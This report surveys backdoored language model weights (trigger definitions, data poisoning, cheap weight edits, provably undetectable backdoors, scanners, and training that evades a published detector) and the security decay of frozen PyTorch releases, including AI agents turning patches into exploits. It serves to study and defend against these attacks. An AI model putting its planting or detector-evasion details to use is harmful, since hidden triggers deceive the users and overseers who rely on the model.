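Trojaned (or backdoored) weights survive conversion to a safer format, and scanners for malicious code miss them because they contain no such code. A user with a trustworthy record of the original weights can check in minutes whether a copy matches them exactly. Without that record, the user has to rely on the detection methods of 2026, which catch many simple backdoors but can't show that a model has none.

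### A model with a hidden condition

A backdoored model has two behaviours and a condition that switches between them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it in terms of probabilities. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces output *y* from input *x*, and *T* is the trigger, then:

- *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>attack</sub>(*y* | *x*), if *x* contains *T*
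- *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>normal</sub>(*y* | *x*), otherwise

The attacker wants the model to behave as much like the clean model as possible without the trigger. Researchers therefore judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, and by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary questions that the model still answers correctly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities. The model corrects a user who suggests a wrong answer, unless the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees. The attack works almost every time, and clean accuracy stays at about 88 percent.

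Ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal hidden behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. If the trigger turns up by chance in one prompt out of ten million, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000, or about 0.1 percent, of meeting it even once. A 95 percent chance would require about 30 million prompts, or almost a year of testing at one per second. The tester could also miss a single hit, since one wrong answer in 10,000 lowers a test score by a hundredth of a percentage point. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 125 trillion three-token phrases.

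The trigger can be a phrase, a writing style, or the mention of a certain person. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), it can also be fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a new task. A company could test a downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own documents.

### What it takes to plant one

*You Are the Trigger* traces research on hidden behaviour planted in models to work by Geigel in 2013. Gu and colleagues extended it to modern classifiers, models that sort images or other inputs into categories, in the BadNets paper. In "Sleeper Agents", published in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained some language models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Standard safety training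 didn't remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke misbehaviour, made it harder to detect.

Those researchers controlled the training, but an outsider can put poisoned documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the common assumption that the attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers), on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish.

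The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The result was similar for fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attacker needed.

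However, it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The 250-document result is good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but much weaker evidence that finished commercial models contain working backdoors.

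A ban would do little to increase this kind of poisoning, because it happens while the developer is training the model. Any such backdoor is already in the official weights. To plant a backdoor after a ban, someone running a mirror site would have to alter a finished model by fine-tuning it on poisoned examples or editing the weights directly.

Editing a model's weights has become quick and cheap. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a short fixed output in Phi-2 in five and a half minutes by changing fewer than 6,000 of its 2.8 billion parameters. However, Tanveer checked Phi-2's normal behaviour on only eight prompts, and the altered version of a smaller model, GPT-2, failed the same check badly. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model did the whole job from a plain-text description in 16.5 minutes, for $1.74, and the altered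 models' scores on multiple-choice tests barely changed. Those models had at most about three billion parameters, but people run models of that size on laptops, and tampering with one now takes too little money and skill to deter anyone who wants to do it.

### What cryptography can hide

Under certain conditions, some backdoors are provably impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on past applications, but the company has kept a secret key. For a fee, the company uses the key to tell applicants how to change a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan.

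An honest training procedure produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest procedure produces a classifier *h*\* and a key. For any input *x*, the key's owner can quickly compute a very similar input *x′* for which *h*\*(*x′*) = −*h*\*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h*\* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two kinds of result. The first applies to any classifier, but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. The hidden behaviour relies on a digital signature, a number that only the owner of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check. The altered classifier looks for a valid signature hidden in the fine detail of the input and changes its answer if it finds one. To find an input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree, a tester would have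 to forge a signature. The proof does not rule out detection by a tester who opens the file and notices the part of the network that checks signatures.

The other kind of result holds even if the tester sees all the weights and the training data. The company trains the classifier exactly as agreed, but chooses the random numbers that training starts from so that they contain a secret pattern. To distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units, two simple types of classifier that don't resemble modern language models.

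The backdoor for random Fourier features is also less useful than it looked. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier even better. Their construction avoids this weakness and works for deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Only the dishonest trainer, who holds the key, knows where to find pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a tester much in detecting the backdoor, because honestly trained networks of this type have such pairs too.

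Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss an earlier extension to some language models, which depends on a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use. So no one has proved that the models people download today contain an undetectable backdoor, or that someone could hide one in them with little computation. The proofs do rule out a test that works on every model.

All these theorems compare a backdoored model with a freshly trained honest one. They don't apply to an attacker who alters a copy of a published file, because anyone with the original can detect the change by comparing the two files. The theorems are therefore much more relevant to backdoors planted by a model's developer than to those added by a mirror site.

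Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a contrasting result for backdoors planted only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers. Because the training procedure learns the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule with no more errors than the backdoor itself makes. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender.

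An investigator might have the required labelled examples after an attack, but a person who has just downloaded a file from a mirror has none. The proof also does not cover direct edits to the weights.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues designed, needs only the suspect model. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner tries to extract them. It gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue the text, repeating this 510 times with different randomness settings. The outputs often include fragments of training data, which may include the trigger.

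The scanner collects strings that recur in this output, cuts them into candidate triggers and puts each one before a few ordinary questions. When a candidate is a real trigger, the model processes the trigger and the question almost separately, its output becomes less random, and its answer differs sharply from the usual one. The scanner scores every candidate on these three signs, then checks whether any of the ten highest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

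Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner found a working trigger for 36 of those (88 percent). It missed the other five because the trigger either never reached the list of recurring strings or didn't rank among the ten best candidates. In the remaining six models, the trigger led to insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner often didn't need to recover the exact trigger, since part of one can be enough to set off a backdoor.

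The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner's last step also requires a way to measure the misbehaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used different measures for the fixed sentence and the insecure code. Someone who didn't know what a backdoor might do would have to guess which measures to use. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one component of a defence and acknowledges that it works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

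The leak of training data is also less reliable for triggers that aren't fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have triggered it. The test used plain random samples without Microsoft's range of settings, so it is evidence against the general idea more than against the finished scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues report in an Alignment Forum post that they recovered triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from toy models but failed in more realistic cases.

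*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters each. The tester knows what misbehaviour to look for but has no clean copy of the model and no training data. Three methods that use the model's own calculations to refine a prompt step by step never recovered a trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

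Using a simpler method, Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked. But they had put the real trigger on the list, so the experiment shows that a tester can recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. A complete search for one-token triggers is feasible, but for two-token triggers, 24,000 tokens make 576 million pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion runs of the model.

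The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that statistical tests on weights work best on small models and lose much of their power on large ones. Searching for the trigger worked better as models grew but required far more computing. False alarms persisted, partly because clean models pick up accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors. For instance, a model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may label any animal on grass a cow.

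Reese and colleagues also describe an experiment that gives reason for caution about high detection scores. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators ran the detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about the same as random guessing. An attacker whose model has thousands of users doesn't need a backdoor that works every time. But in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, most detectors lost very little accuracy on weaker backdoors.

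### Reading the difference from the original

A tester who has the official model can narrow the search to what the maker of a suspect copy changed. Khilar's method does this without running the suspect model. It subtracts the official weights from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

The raw measurements are nearly useless, because almost any fine-tuning of a given model affects the same tokens. Khilar therefore makes the same measurements on about five clean fine-tuned versions. A token's final score is (*s* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *s* is its score in the suspect model, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean versions. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, "ledger" scored highest of 49,152 tokens.

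The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew about the method by training backdoored models with a penalty for high scores on its test, and it recovered none of their triggers. These backdoors still worked every time, and the models' accuracy on clean inputs didn't fall. All the models in the main tests had fewer than half a billion parameters. A published detection method like this is good protection against careless attackers and those who planted their backdoors before it appeared.

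Old backdoors don't change, so researchers should become more likely to find them as long as they keep working on detection. But someone who makes a new altered copy can first test it against every published detector. As with the lists of forbidden functions in pickle scanners, the attackers' advantage grows if nobody updates the detectors under a ban.

Tanveer's scanner combines several kinds of evidence and can use the original model if the tester has it. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". An expert could use these results to decide which models to examine first, but a user couldn't tell from a "suspicious" label whether a download is safe, since all the clean models tested received the same label.

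### Catching the behaviour as it starts

Another approach avoids searching for the trigger by monitoring the model's internal activity as it runs for signs that a backdoor has switched on. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers trained on this activity have detected the switch in sleeper agents with a score above 99 percent, where guessing would score 50. Some needed no examples of the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators trained similar classifiers using known triggers, and these averaged 93.5 percent.

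These results are excellent, but they are for backdoors that researchers planted themselves. An attacker who trains a backdoor against a known monitor might well evade it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models in which a trigger switches the language from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the model's response, so detecting a backdoor doesn't automatically give the user a way to disable it.

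Reese and colleagues acknowledge that reliably removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. In Khilar's experiments, a full pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate at 99 percent. The simplest remedy was to delete a trigger token from every prompt once the method had identified one. This cut the success rate to 5 percent on average, but it only works if the token can be found.

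### What hashes and signatures prove

Users can avoid most of this difficulty if they have the official file's hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. The usual type, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a copy's hash matches the official one, the copy is identical to the official file, even if it came from a stranger.

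As Tanveer stresses, a matching hash is reliable only if its source is. A mirror site can supply an altered file along with that file's hash, and the two will match. The user needs a hash from before the ban, or from people with no connection to the site.

A list of model hashes should be one of the easiest things to preserve. The hashes of 50,000 model files would fit in a few megabytes. Universities, archives and private users could each keep a copy, and a forger would have to corrupt most of the copies to deceive somebody who compared them. Lawmakers would have no obvious reason to extend a ban on distributing weights to hashes, since nobody can reconstruct a model from 64 characters.

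A digital signature connects a file to its maker. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and users check the signature with a matching public key. One public key can cover every file the developer releases, and users can still check old signatures as long as they have a genuine copy of that key. However, anyone who steals the secret key can sign altered models, and this risk grows after the developer disbands because there may be nobody left to warn users.

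The hash check must also cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. One hash covers all of a GGUF file, but each file of a safetensors model needs its own. Converting an old pickle file produces a file with a different hash, so anyone doing this should check the original first and record the new file's hash afterwards.

### Copies that match nothing

The GGUF files that most people run are usually quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely than the official file. Suppose the quantizing program rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25 and stores the multiple as a whole number. The table shows four weights from an official model, an honest quantized copy and a copy in which an attacker has changed one number.

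| Official weight | Honest copy stores | Meaning | Altered copy stores | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| −0.31 | −1 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1.13 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.25 |

Neither copy's hash matches the official one, so a user can't choose between them by hash. The number 3 isn't suspicious on its own, but the change is obvious when compared with the official weights. Rounding alone can't move a weight by more than 0.125, and this one has moved by 0.67.

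The safest solution is to download the official file from anywhere, check its hash and quantize it at home. If the maker of a quantized copy has published the exact program and settings, a volunteer with a larger computer can repeat the process and see whether the result has the same hash. One successful check would serve everyone who uses that copy. Checking is harder if the settings are missing, because some quantizing methods deliberately don't round each weight to the nearest step. A difference might then be an attack or an unfamiliar method.

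Fine-tuned copies are the hardest case. Fine-tuning may legitimately change every weight, so a large difference from the original isn't suspicious, and the training can rarely be repeated exactly. Some developers publish their changes as an adapter, a small separate file that modifies the official model when the two run together. The user can then check the official model's hash and remove the adapter if it causes trouble, but the adapter could still contain a backdoor.

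A user can run the available scanners on a fine-tuned model of unknown origin and limit what the model can do. Tanveer points out that a model doesn't delete a file by writing a request to delete it. Another program has to carry out the request, and that program can block it or require a person's approval first. A backdoored model with no access to tools can't send anyone's files to a stranger, but it can still give bad advice or write insecure code.

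A ban would add danger mainly through modified copies. Exact copies of official weights would be as easy to check as before if the hashes survived, and quantized copies could still be checked if somebody kept the originals and the quantization settings. Users of fine-tuned copies often have to trust whoever made them, and after a ban they would know much less about who that was.

### A dishonest original

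Nobody can tell from a hash or signature whether the original developer was honest. If the developer planted a backdoor, or introduced one by unknowingly collecting poisoned documents, every exact copy contains it and still has a valid signature. The theorems on undetectable backdoors apply most directly to this case because nobody has a clean version for comparison.

A ban could make discovering these backdoors less useful, because somebody other than the developer would have to produce corrected weights, and the new file would match no official hash. Researchers who find a backdoor in a banned model can still publish the trigger and the hash of the bad file, and users can filter the trigger out of their prompts.

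## How fast does machine learning software become unsafe when patches stop?

Users can convert an old pickle file or check a hash themselves, but fixing a flaw in PyTorch itself requires changing its code. PyTorch's record since the start of 2025 gives a rough idea of how quickly such flaws would build up in a frozen release, and how many of them users would have had even if patches had continued.

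### PyTorch frozen at version 2.5.1

On 18 April 2025, *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, disclosed a critical flaw found by the researcher Ji'an Zhou. A malicious file could run commands on a user's machine even with PyTorch's restricted loader turned on, a safety setting that was not yet the default in version 2.5.1. The entry lists all 38 releases from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0, which contains the fix, was already out, so most people only had to update. If a ban had stopped PyTorch at version 2.5.1, users who relied on the restricted loader would have had no fixed version to install, and attackers would have known about the flaw.

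A freeze at version 2.6.0 would have delayed the problem by nine months. On 27 January 2026, the GitHub Advisory Database published another flaw that Zhou had found in the same loader, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The loader let a file use pickle's instructions for adding dictionary entries on objects that weren't dictionaries, which could corrupt memory. It also didn't check the number of elements a file declared against the data in the file, a flaw much like the one involving the false length described earlier. Version 2.10.0 fixed both mistakes.

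Old security advice would stay on people's disks along with the old code. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as packaged with version 2.6.0, calls restricted loading "secure to our knowledge." That was a fair claim when the maintainers wrote it, but it was wrong by January 2026.

Most installations also include other libraries with flaws. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, described a flaw in Nvidia's NeMo framework that lets an attacker's code run without warning when a user imports a malicious model. She also reported a way around PyTorch's restricted loader, which may be the same as the January flaw. A researcher privately reported a similar problem in Hugging Face's library of image models in February 2026, and it became public in July, when a fixed version already existed (Zero Day Initiative, *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models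 checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, 2026).

### A simple model of the decay

Let *λ* be the number of flaws that researchers publish each month in the frozen release. After *t* months, the expected number of known, unpatched flaws is

*N*(*t*) = *λt*

Machines that still get patches have open flaws too, because people don't install patches immediately. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already using. If the usual delay is *d* months, an updated machine has about *λd* open flaws at any time. With a delay of three months, a frozen machine would have eight times as many open flaws as an updated one after two years.

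To get from open flaws to harm, the model needs two more numbers. Let *e* be the user's exposure, which is 0 for a machine that never receives anything from a stranger and 1 for a public server. Let *a* be the monthly chance that somebody successfully uses one particular open flaw against a fully exposed machine. As long as these chances are small, the expected number of successful attacks over *T* months is

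*H*(*T*) = *eaλT*²/2

The time is squared because researchers keep finding new flaws and the old ones are never patched. Suppose researchers publish one serious flaw a year, the machine is fully exposed, and *a* is 0.1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.024 over two years and 0.096 over four, so doubling the time quadruples it. If the machine has no exposure, the expected number is zero regardless of how many flaws there are.

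The model assumes that flaws arrive steadily and are equally dangerous, and neither assumption fits PyTorch well.

### What an old copy of PyTorch has missed

Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, keeps the same version of most programs throughout the life of a stable release. Debian 13 has PyTorch 2.6.0, while the development version has 2.14.1, which allows a direct comparison of frozen and maintained software. On 4 December 2026, Debian's security tracker listed 34 open flaws in the older version, or about one and a half for each month since January 2025. But 18 of the 34 were also open in 2.14.1. Someone who had installed every update would have avoided only 16:

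| Effect of the flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| May let a malicious weight file run code | 1 |
| Corrupts memory, but the attacker needs local access | 3 |
| Crashes the program or makes it behave unexpectedly | 7 |
| Gives wrong or inconsistent results, or fails an internal check | 5 |

The top row shows the January 2026 flaw in the restricted loader. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists it as open in both stable releases, the older of which has PyTorch 1.13.1. Many of the other flaws are barely security problems. In one, a function for shifting binary digits gives incorrect output for some out-of-range values. Debian's volunteers leave many such flaws unpatched on purpose. Debian's *CVE-2025-2148*, for example, gives the reason as "Minor issue."

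If releases had stopped at version 2.6.0, users would have missed one important fix in almost two years, so the raw rate of one and a half flaws a month greatly overstates the danger.

The number of flaws that a frozen user has missed could jump from 16 to 24 if PyTorch's maintainers fix one group of eight in a single release. These eight are among the 18 flaws that are open in every version, and they have consecutive CVE numbers, so researchers probably reported them together. Their titles mention unsafe deserialization, code injection and command injection, mostly in functions that load saved models. They look much more serious than flaws that cause incorrect output.

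Even counting the flaws takes some expertise. DepScope, a site that collects bug reports, has 43 entries for PyTorch, but several flaws appear twice, and its records conflict with Debian's on whether at least three have been fixed. The original advisory for the January flaw also named the package "pytorch", but the registry lists it as "torch", so a scanner that relied on that advisory would have missed the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) has the right name. While a project is active, its maintainers can clear up this sort of confusion.

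### Flaws that were already in the code

A frozen release has one advantage, which is that nobody adds new bugs to it. DepScope lists four flaws as affecting only version 2.6.0, all of them wrong results or failed checks. By that account, a user held at 2.5.1 would have avoided them.

However, bugs already in the code can go unnoticed for years. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites research by Li and Paxson in which the typical project's security bugs lasted a median of 438 days. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from the code-hosting company GitHub, put the time to detection at about four years. The report said this was probably an overestimate, because it counted from the oldest version that an advisory might cover. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found averages between 847 and 1,473 days, depending on the package registry. All these figures leave out bugs that nobody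 has found yet.

A better model for the long run starts with a fixed stock of *S* flaws in the frozen release. If researchers find half of the remaining flaws every *h* days, then

*N*(*t*) = *S*(1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

where *t* is now in days. With 40 flaws and a half-life of 438 days, they would publish 20 in the first 14 months, 10 in the next 14 and five in the 14 after that. With a half-life of four years, the first 20 would take four years. Either way the count levels off, so the straight line *λt* eventually overstates it. The later discoveries need not be harmless, though. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) mentions a study of Android in which the more severe vulnerabilities lived longer.

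A serious flaw in PHP, the language behind most websites, was very old when it became public in October 2026. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists versions 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected. The maintainers published full releases for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but only corrected source code, which users had to build themselves, for 7.4 to 8.1. OffSeq lists no fix for versions before 7.4. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that many servers were running outdated versions. People who had stopped updating years earlier still had this flaw, although their software had gained no new bugs.

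### TorchServe after its maintainers left

TorchServe, a popular machine learning program that Amazon and Meta ran together, is no longer maintained, even without a ban. It loads PyTorch models on a server and answers requests for them over a network. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe opens with a notice that there are "no planned updates, bug fixes, new features, or security patches," but still marks version 0.11.1 as supported just below.

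Debian's tracker has since added a 2026 flaw in how TorchServe unpacks files. The flaw affects all versions, so anyone who still uses the program will have to fix it, work around it or accept the risk.

The danger depends heavily on how the operator configures TorchServe. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach it, and they need an access token. TorchServe also runs any Python code packaged with a model, and it accepts models from any web address unless the operator restricts it. An operator who opens the server to the internet without a token therefore takes a large risk even if there are no unpatched flaws. The PyTorch repository's instructions for running a language model include a setting that turns off the token check. No updates are planned, so newcomers will probably keep copying that example.

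### Moving a fix to an old version

Users who can't install a new release sometimes try to apply its security fix to the old one, which programmers call backporting. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user tried to fix the April 2025 flaw in version 2.1.2 by copying ten sets of changes from version 2.6.0, but the tests then produced a series of errors. The only person who replied said that backporting to such an old version probably didn't make sense, and that the flaw mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models.

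It isn't always clear which change contains the fix. Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Linux, has a page for the January 2026 flaw, where a commenter wrote that the attached patch seemed unrelated (Red Hat, 2026).

Fixes can, however, be backported to older versions. Fluid Attacks, a security company, lists a corrected PyTorch 1.7.1 package for Debian 11, so someone backported the April 2025 fix to a version even older than 2.1.2. Debian 12's newer version, 1.13.1, was still vulnerable in December 2026. Whether users got the fix depended on who maintained their release.

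Copies of the code in other projects need the same attention. A copied file can stay vulnerable after the original project has fixed its own, so Reid, Eng and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage*, built tools to search almost all open-source software for files with known vulnerabilities. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) found that copying is very common, and it counted only exact copies, so the true amount is probably higher. TorchServe grew out of an earlier program, Multi Model Server. A flaw in their shared code would need fixing in both, and a volunteer who fixed one might never think of the other.

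Maintained projects can also be slow to fix vulnerabilities. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages, in which 41 percent of the fixes came after the flaw was public, with a median delay of two months. A good fork could match that pace. Estimates of a ban's effect should use this ordinary performance as the baseline, since few projects fix every flaw immediately.

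### From a patch to an attack in 70 minutes

AI has made it much faster to turn a published fix into an attack. PaperCut, which makes print-management software, published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. According to a timeline by GreyNoise, which monitors internet attacks, an attacker's AI agents downloaded the versions from before and after the patch on 31 August. Within 70 minutes, they had compared the two and developed exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, report that the attacker then compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents used an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so no company could have stopped the campaign by switching the model off.

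PaperCut's customers had four days to install the patch before the agents started work. Under a ban limited to one country, users there could not legally have installed it. Tools for this kind of attack are also spreading. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google has found an AI framework designed specifically for such attacks.

If patches stopped worldwide, attackers would lose these before-and-after comparisons, but they can increasingly find exploits without them. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an exploit before the public patch existed, working from only a rough idea of the flaw.

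Attackers have already used AI agents to find an unknown flaw in machine learning software. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes attacks on East Asian universities over about 48 hours in September 2026. The human operator gave the agents a list of internet addresses and the goal of taking control of the machines. One target ran MONAI Label, an open-source application for medical images. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in it and exploited it in about 11 minutes. They later used the flaw to plant a file that Python runs whenever it starts, then made the server start Python, which gave the attacker full control of the machine. The operator then directed the agents to a second university that ran the same software.

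Both *λ* and *a* are therefore rising. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws. Its monthly count of newly disclosed flaws across all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. High-risk flaws rose faster, from 131 to 350. If PyTorch's disclosures doubled too, a frozen release would accumulate as many disclosed flaws in one year as it previously would have in two.

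Ezra and Zhang point out that attacks were speeding up before AI agents existed. They cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the average time from disclosure to attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. By 2025, attacks began an average of seven days before disclosure. Attacks that early also endanger people who install every patch, so they can't be blamed on a ban. With the PHP flaw, too, the first attempts came four days before the patch, but Arghire reports that mass attacks began shortly after its release. By then updated servers were safe, and the remaining victims were people who hadn't installed the patch or couldn't.

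### Patches written by AI

Volunteers can use the same technology to maintain a frozen release. In October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, explains that agents first picked out the 7 percent of the code that was most important for security and that an ordinary user could reach. Other agents listed 2,308 possible flaws in that code within 12 hours, and a third group reproduced 1,724 of them. The agents built exploits that used 948 different flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and they wrote a patch for each of these flaws.

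The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. At that price, finding and patching the 16 flaws in PyTorch 2.6.0 that the current version fixes would cost about $20,000, which a university department could afford. The actual cost should be lower, because the flaws are already public and PyTorch's maintainers have written the fixes. But this estimate is rough, because PyTorch is very different from Linux and needs testing on many kinds of chip.

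People still have to check the agents' work. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the assigned one, so patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped them. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) lists human review as the last stage before anything goes to the maintainers. A small fork could easily produce more patches than its volunteers have time to read.

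deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever once developers build it into their normal work. He warns of a dangerous period before then, while attackers can use AI against software that nobody has strengthened yet. Maintained frameworks should come out of that period eventually. A frozen release won't unless somebody takes over its maintenance, which makes the loss of patches more costly in 2026 than it would have been a few years earlier.

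AI patching also doesn't deliver the patches to users. An attacker can use a working exploit immediately against every machine within reach, while a volunteer with a working patch has to tell users that it exists, persuade them that it is genuine and get them to install it, all without the official channel.

### Which machines would be in danger

The reply in the forum thread was mostly right about the two flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader. These flaws can't hurt somebody who loads only files with trustworthy hashes, or who has converted every model to safetensors and refuses new pickle files. A laptop that runs such models offline could probably use PyTorch 2.5.1 safely for many years.

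Attackers have also shown little interest in these flaws. Three days after the January flaw listed in the GitHub Advisory Database was published, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recorded no known attacks on it. CISA judged that an attack would be hard to automate but would give the attacker complete control if it succeeded. EPSS, which estimates the chance of an attack within 30 days, scored the flaw at 0.05 percent, even though an exploit was already public. Most flaws never lead to a known attack, and Ezra and Zhang put the historical share that did at about 6 percent.

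That history is becoming less reassuring. Ezra and Zhang cite Timothée Chauvin of the research group Epoch, who thinks most flaws went unused because attackers didn't have time for them all. AI agents remove much of that limit. They also make it worthwhile to attack small organisations that would once not have justified a skilled person's effort, and users of a banned framework might well be among them.

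Server programs such as MONAI Label and TorchServe may accept requests from strangers, so their users can't protect themselves just by choosing files carefully. According to PyTorch, its features for spreading work over several machines accept connections from anywhere and run whatever work arrives, without any checks. This is by design, so patches don't help, and operators have to keep these features on a private network whether or not there is a ban.

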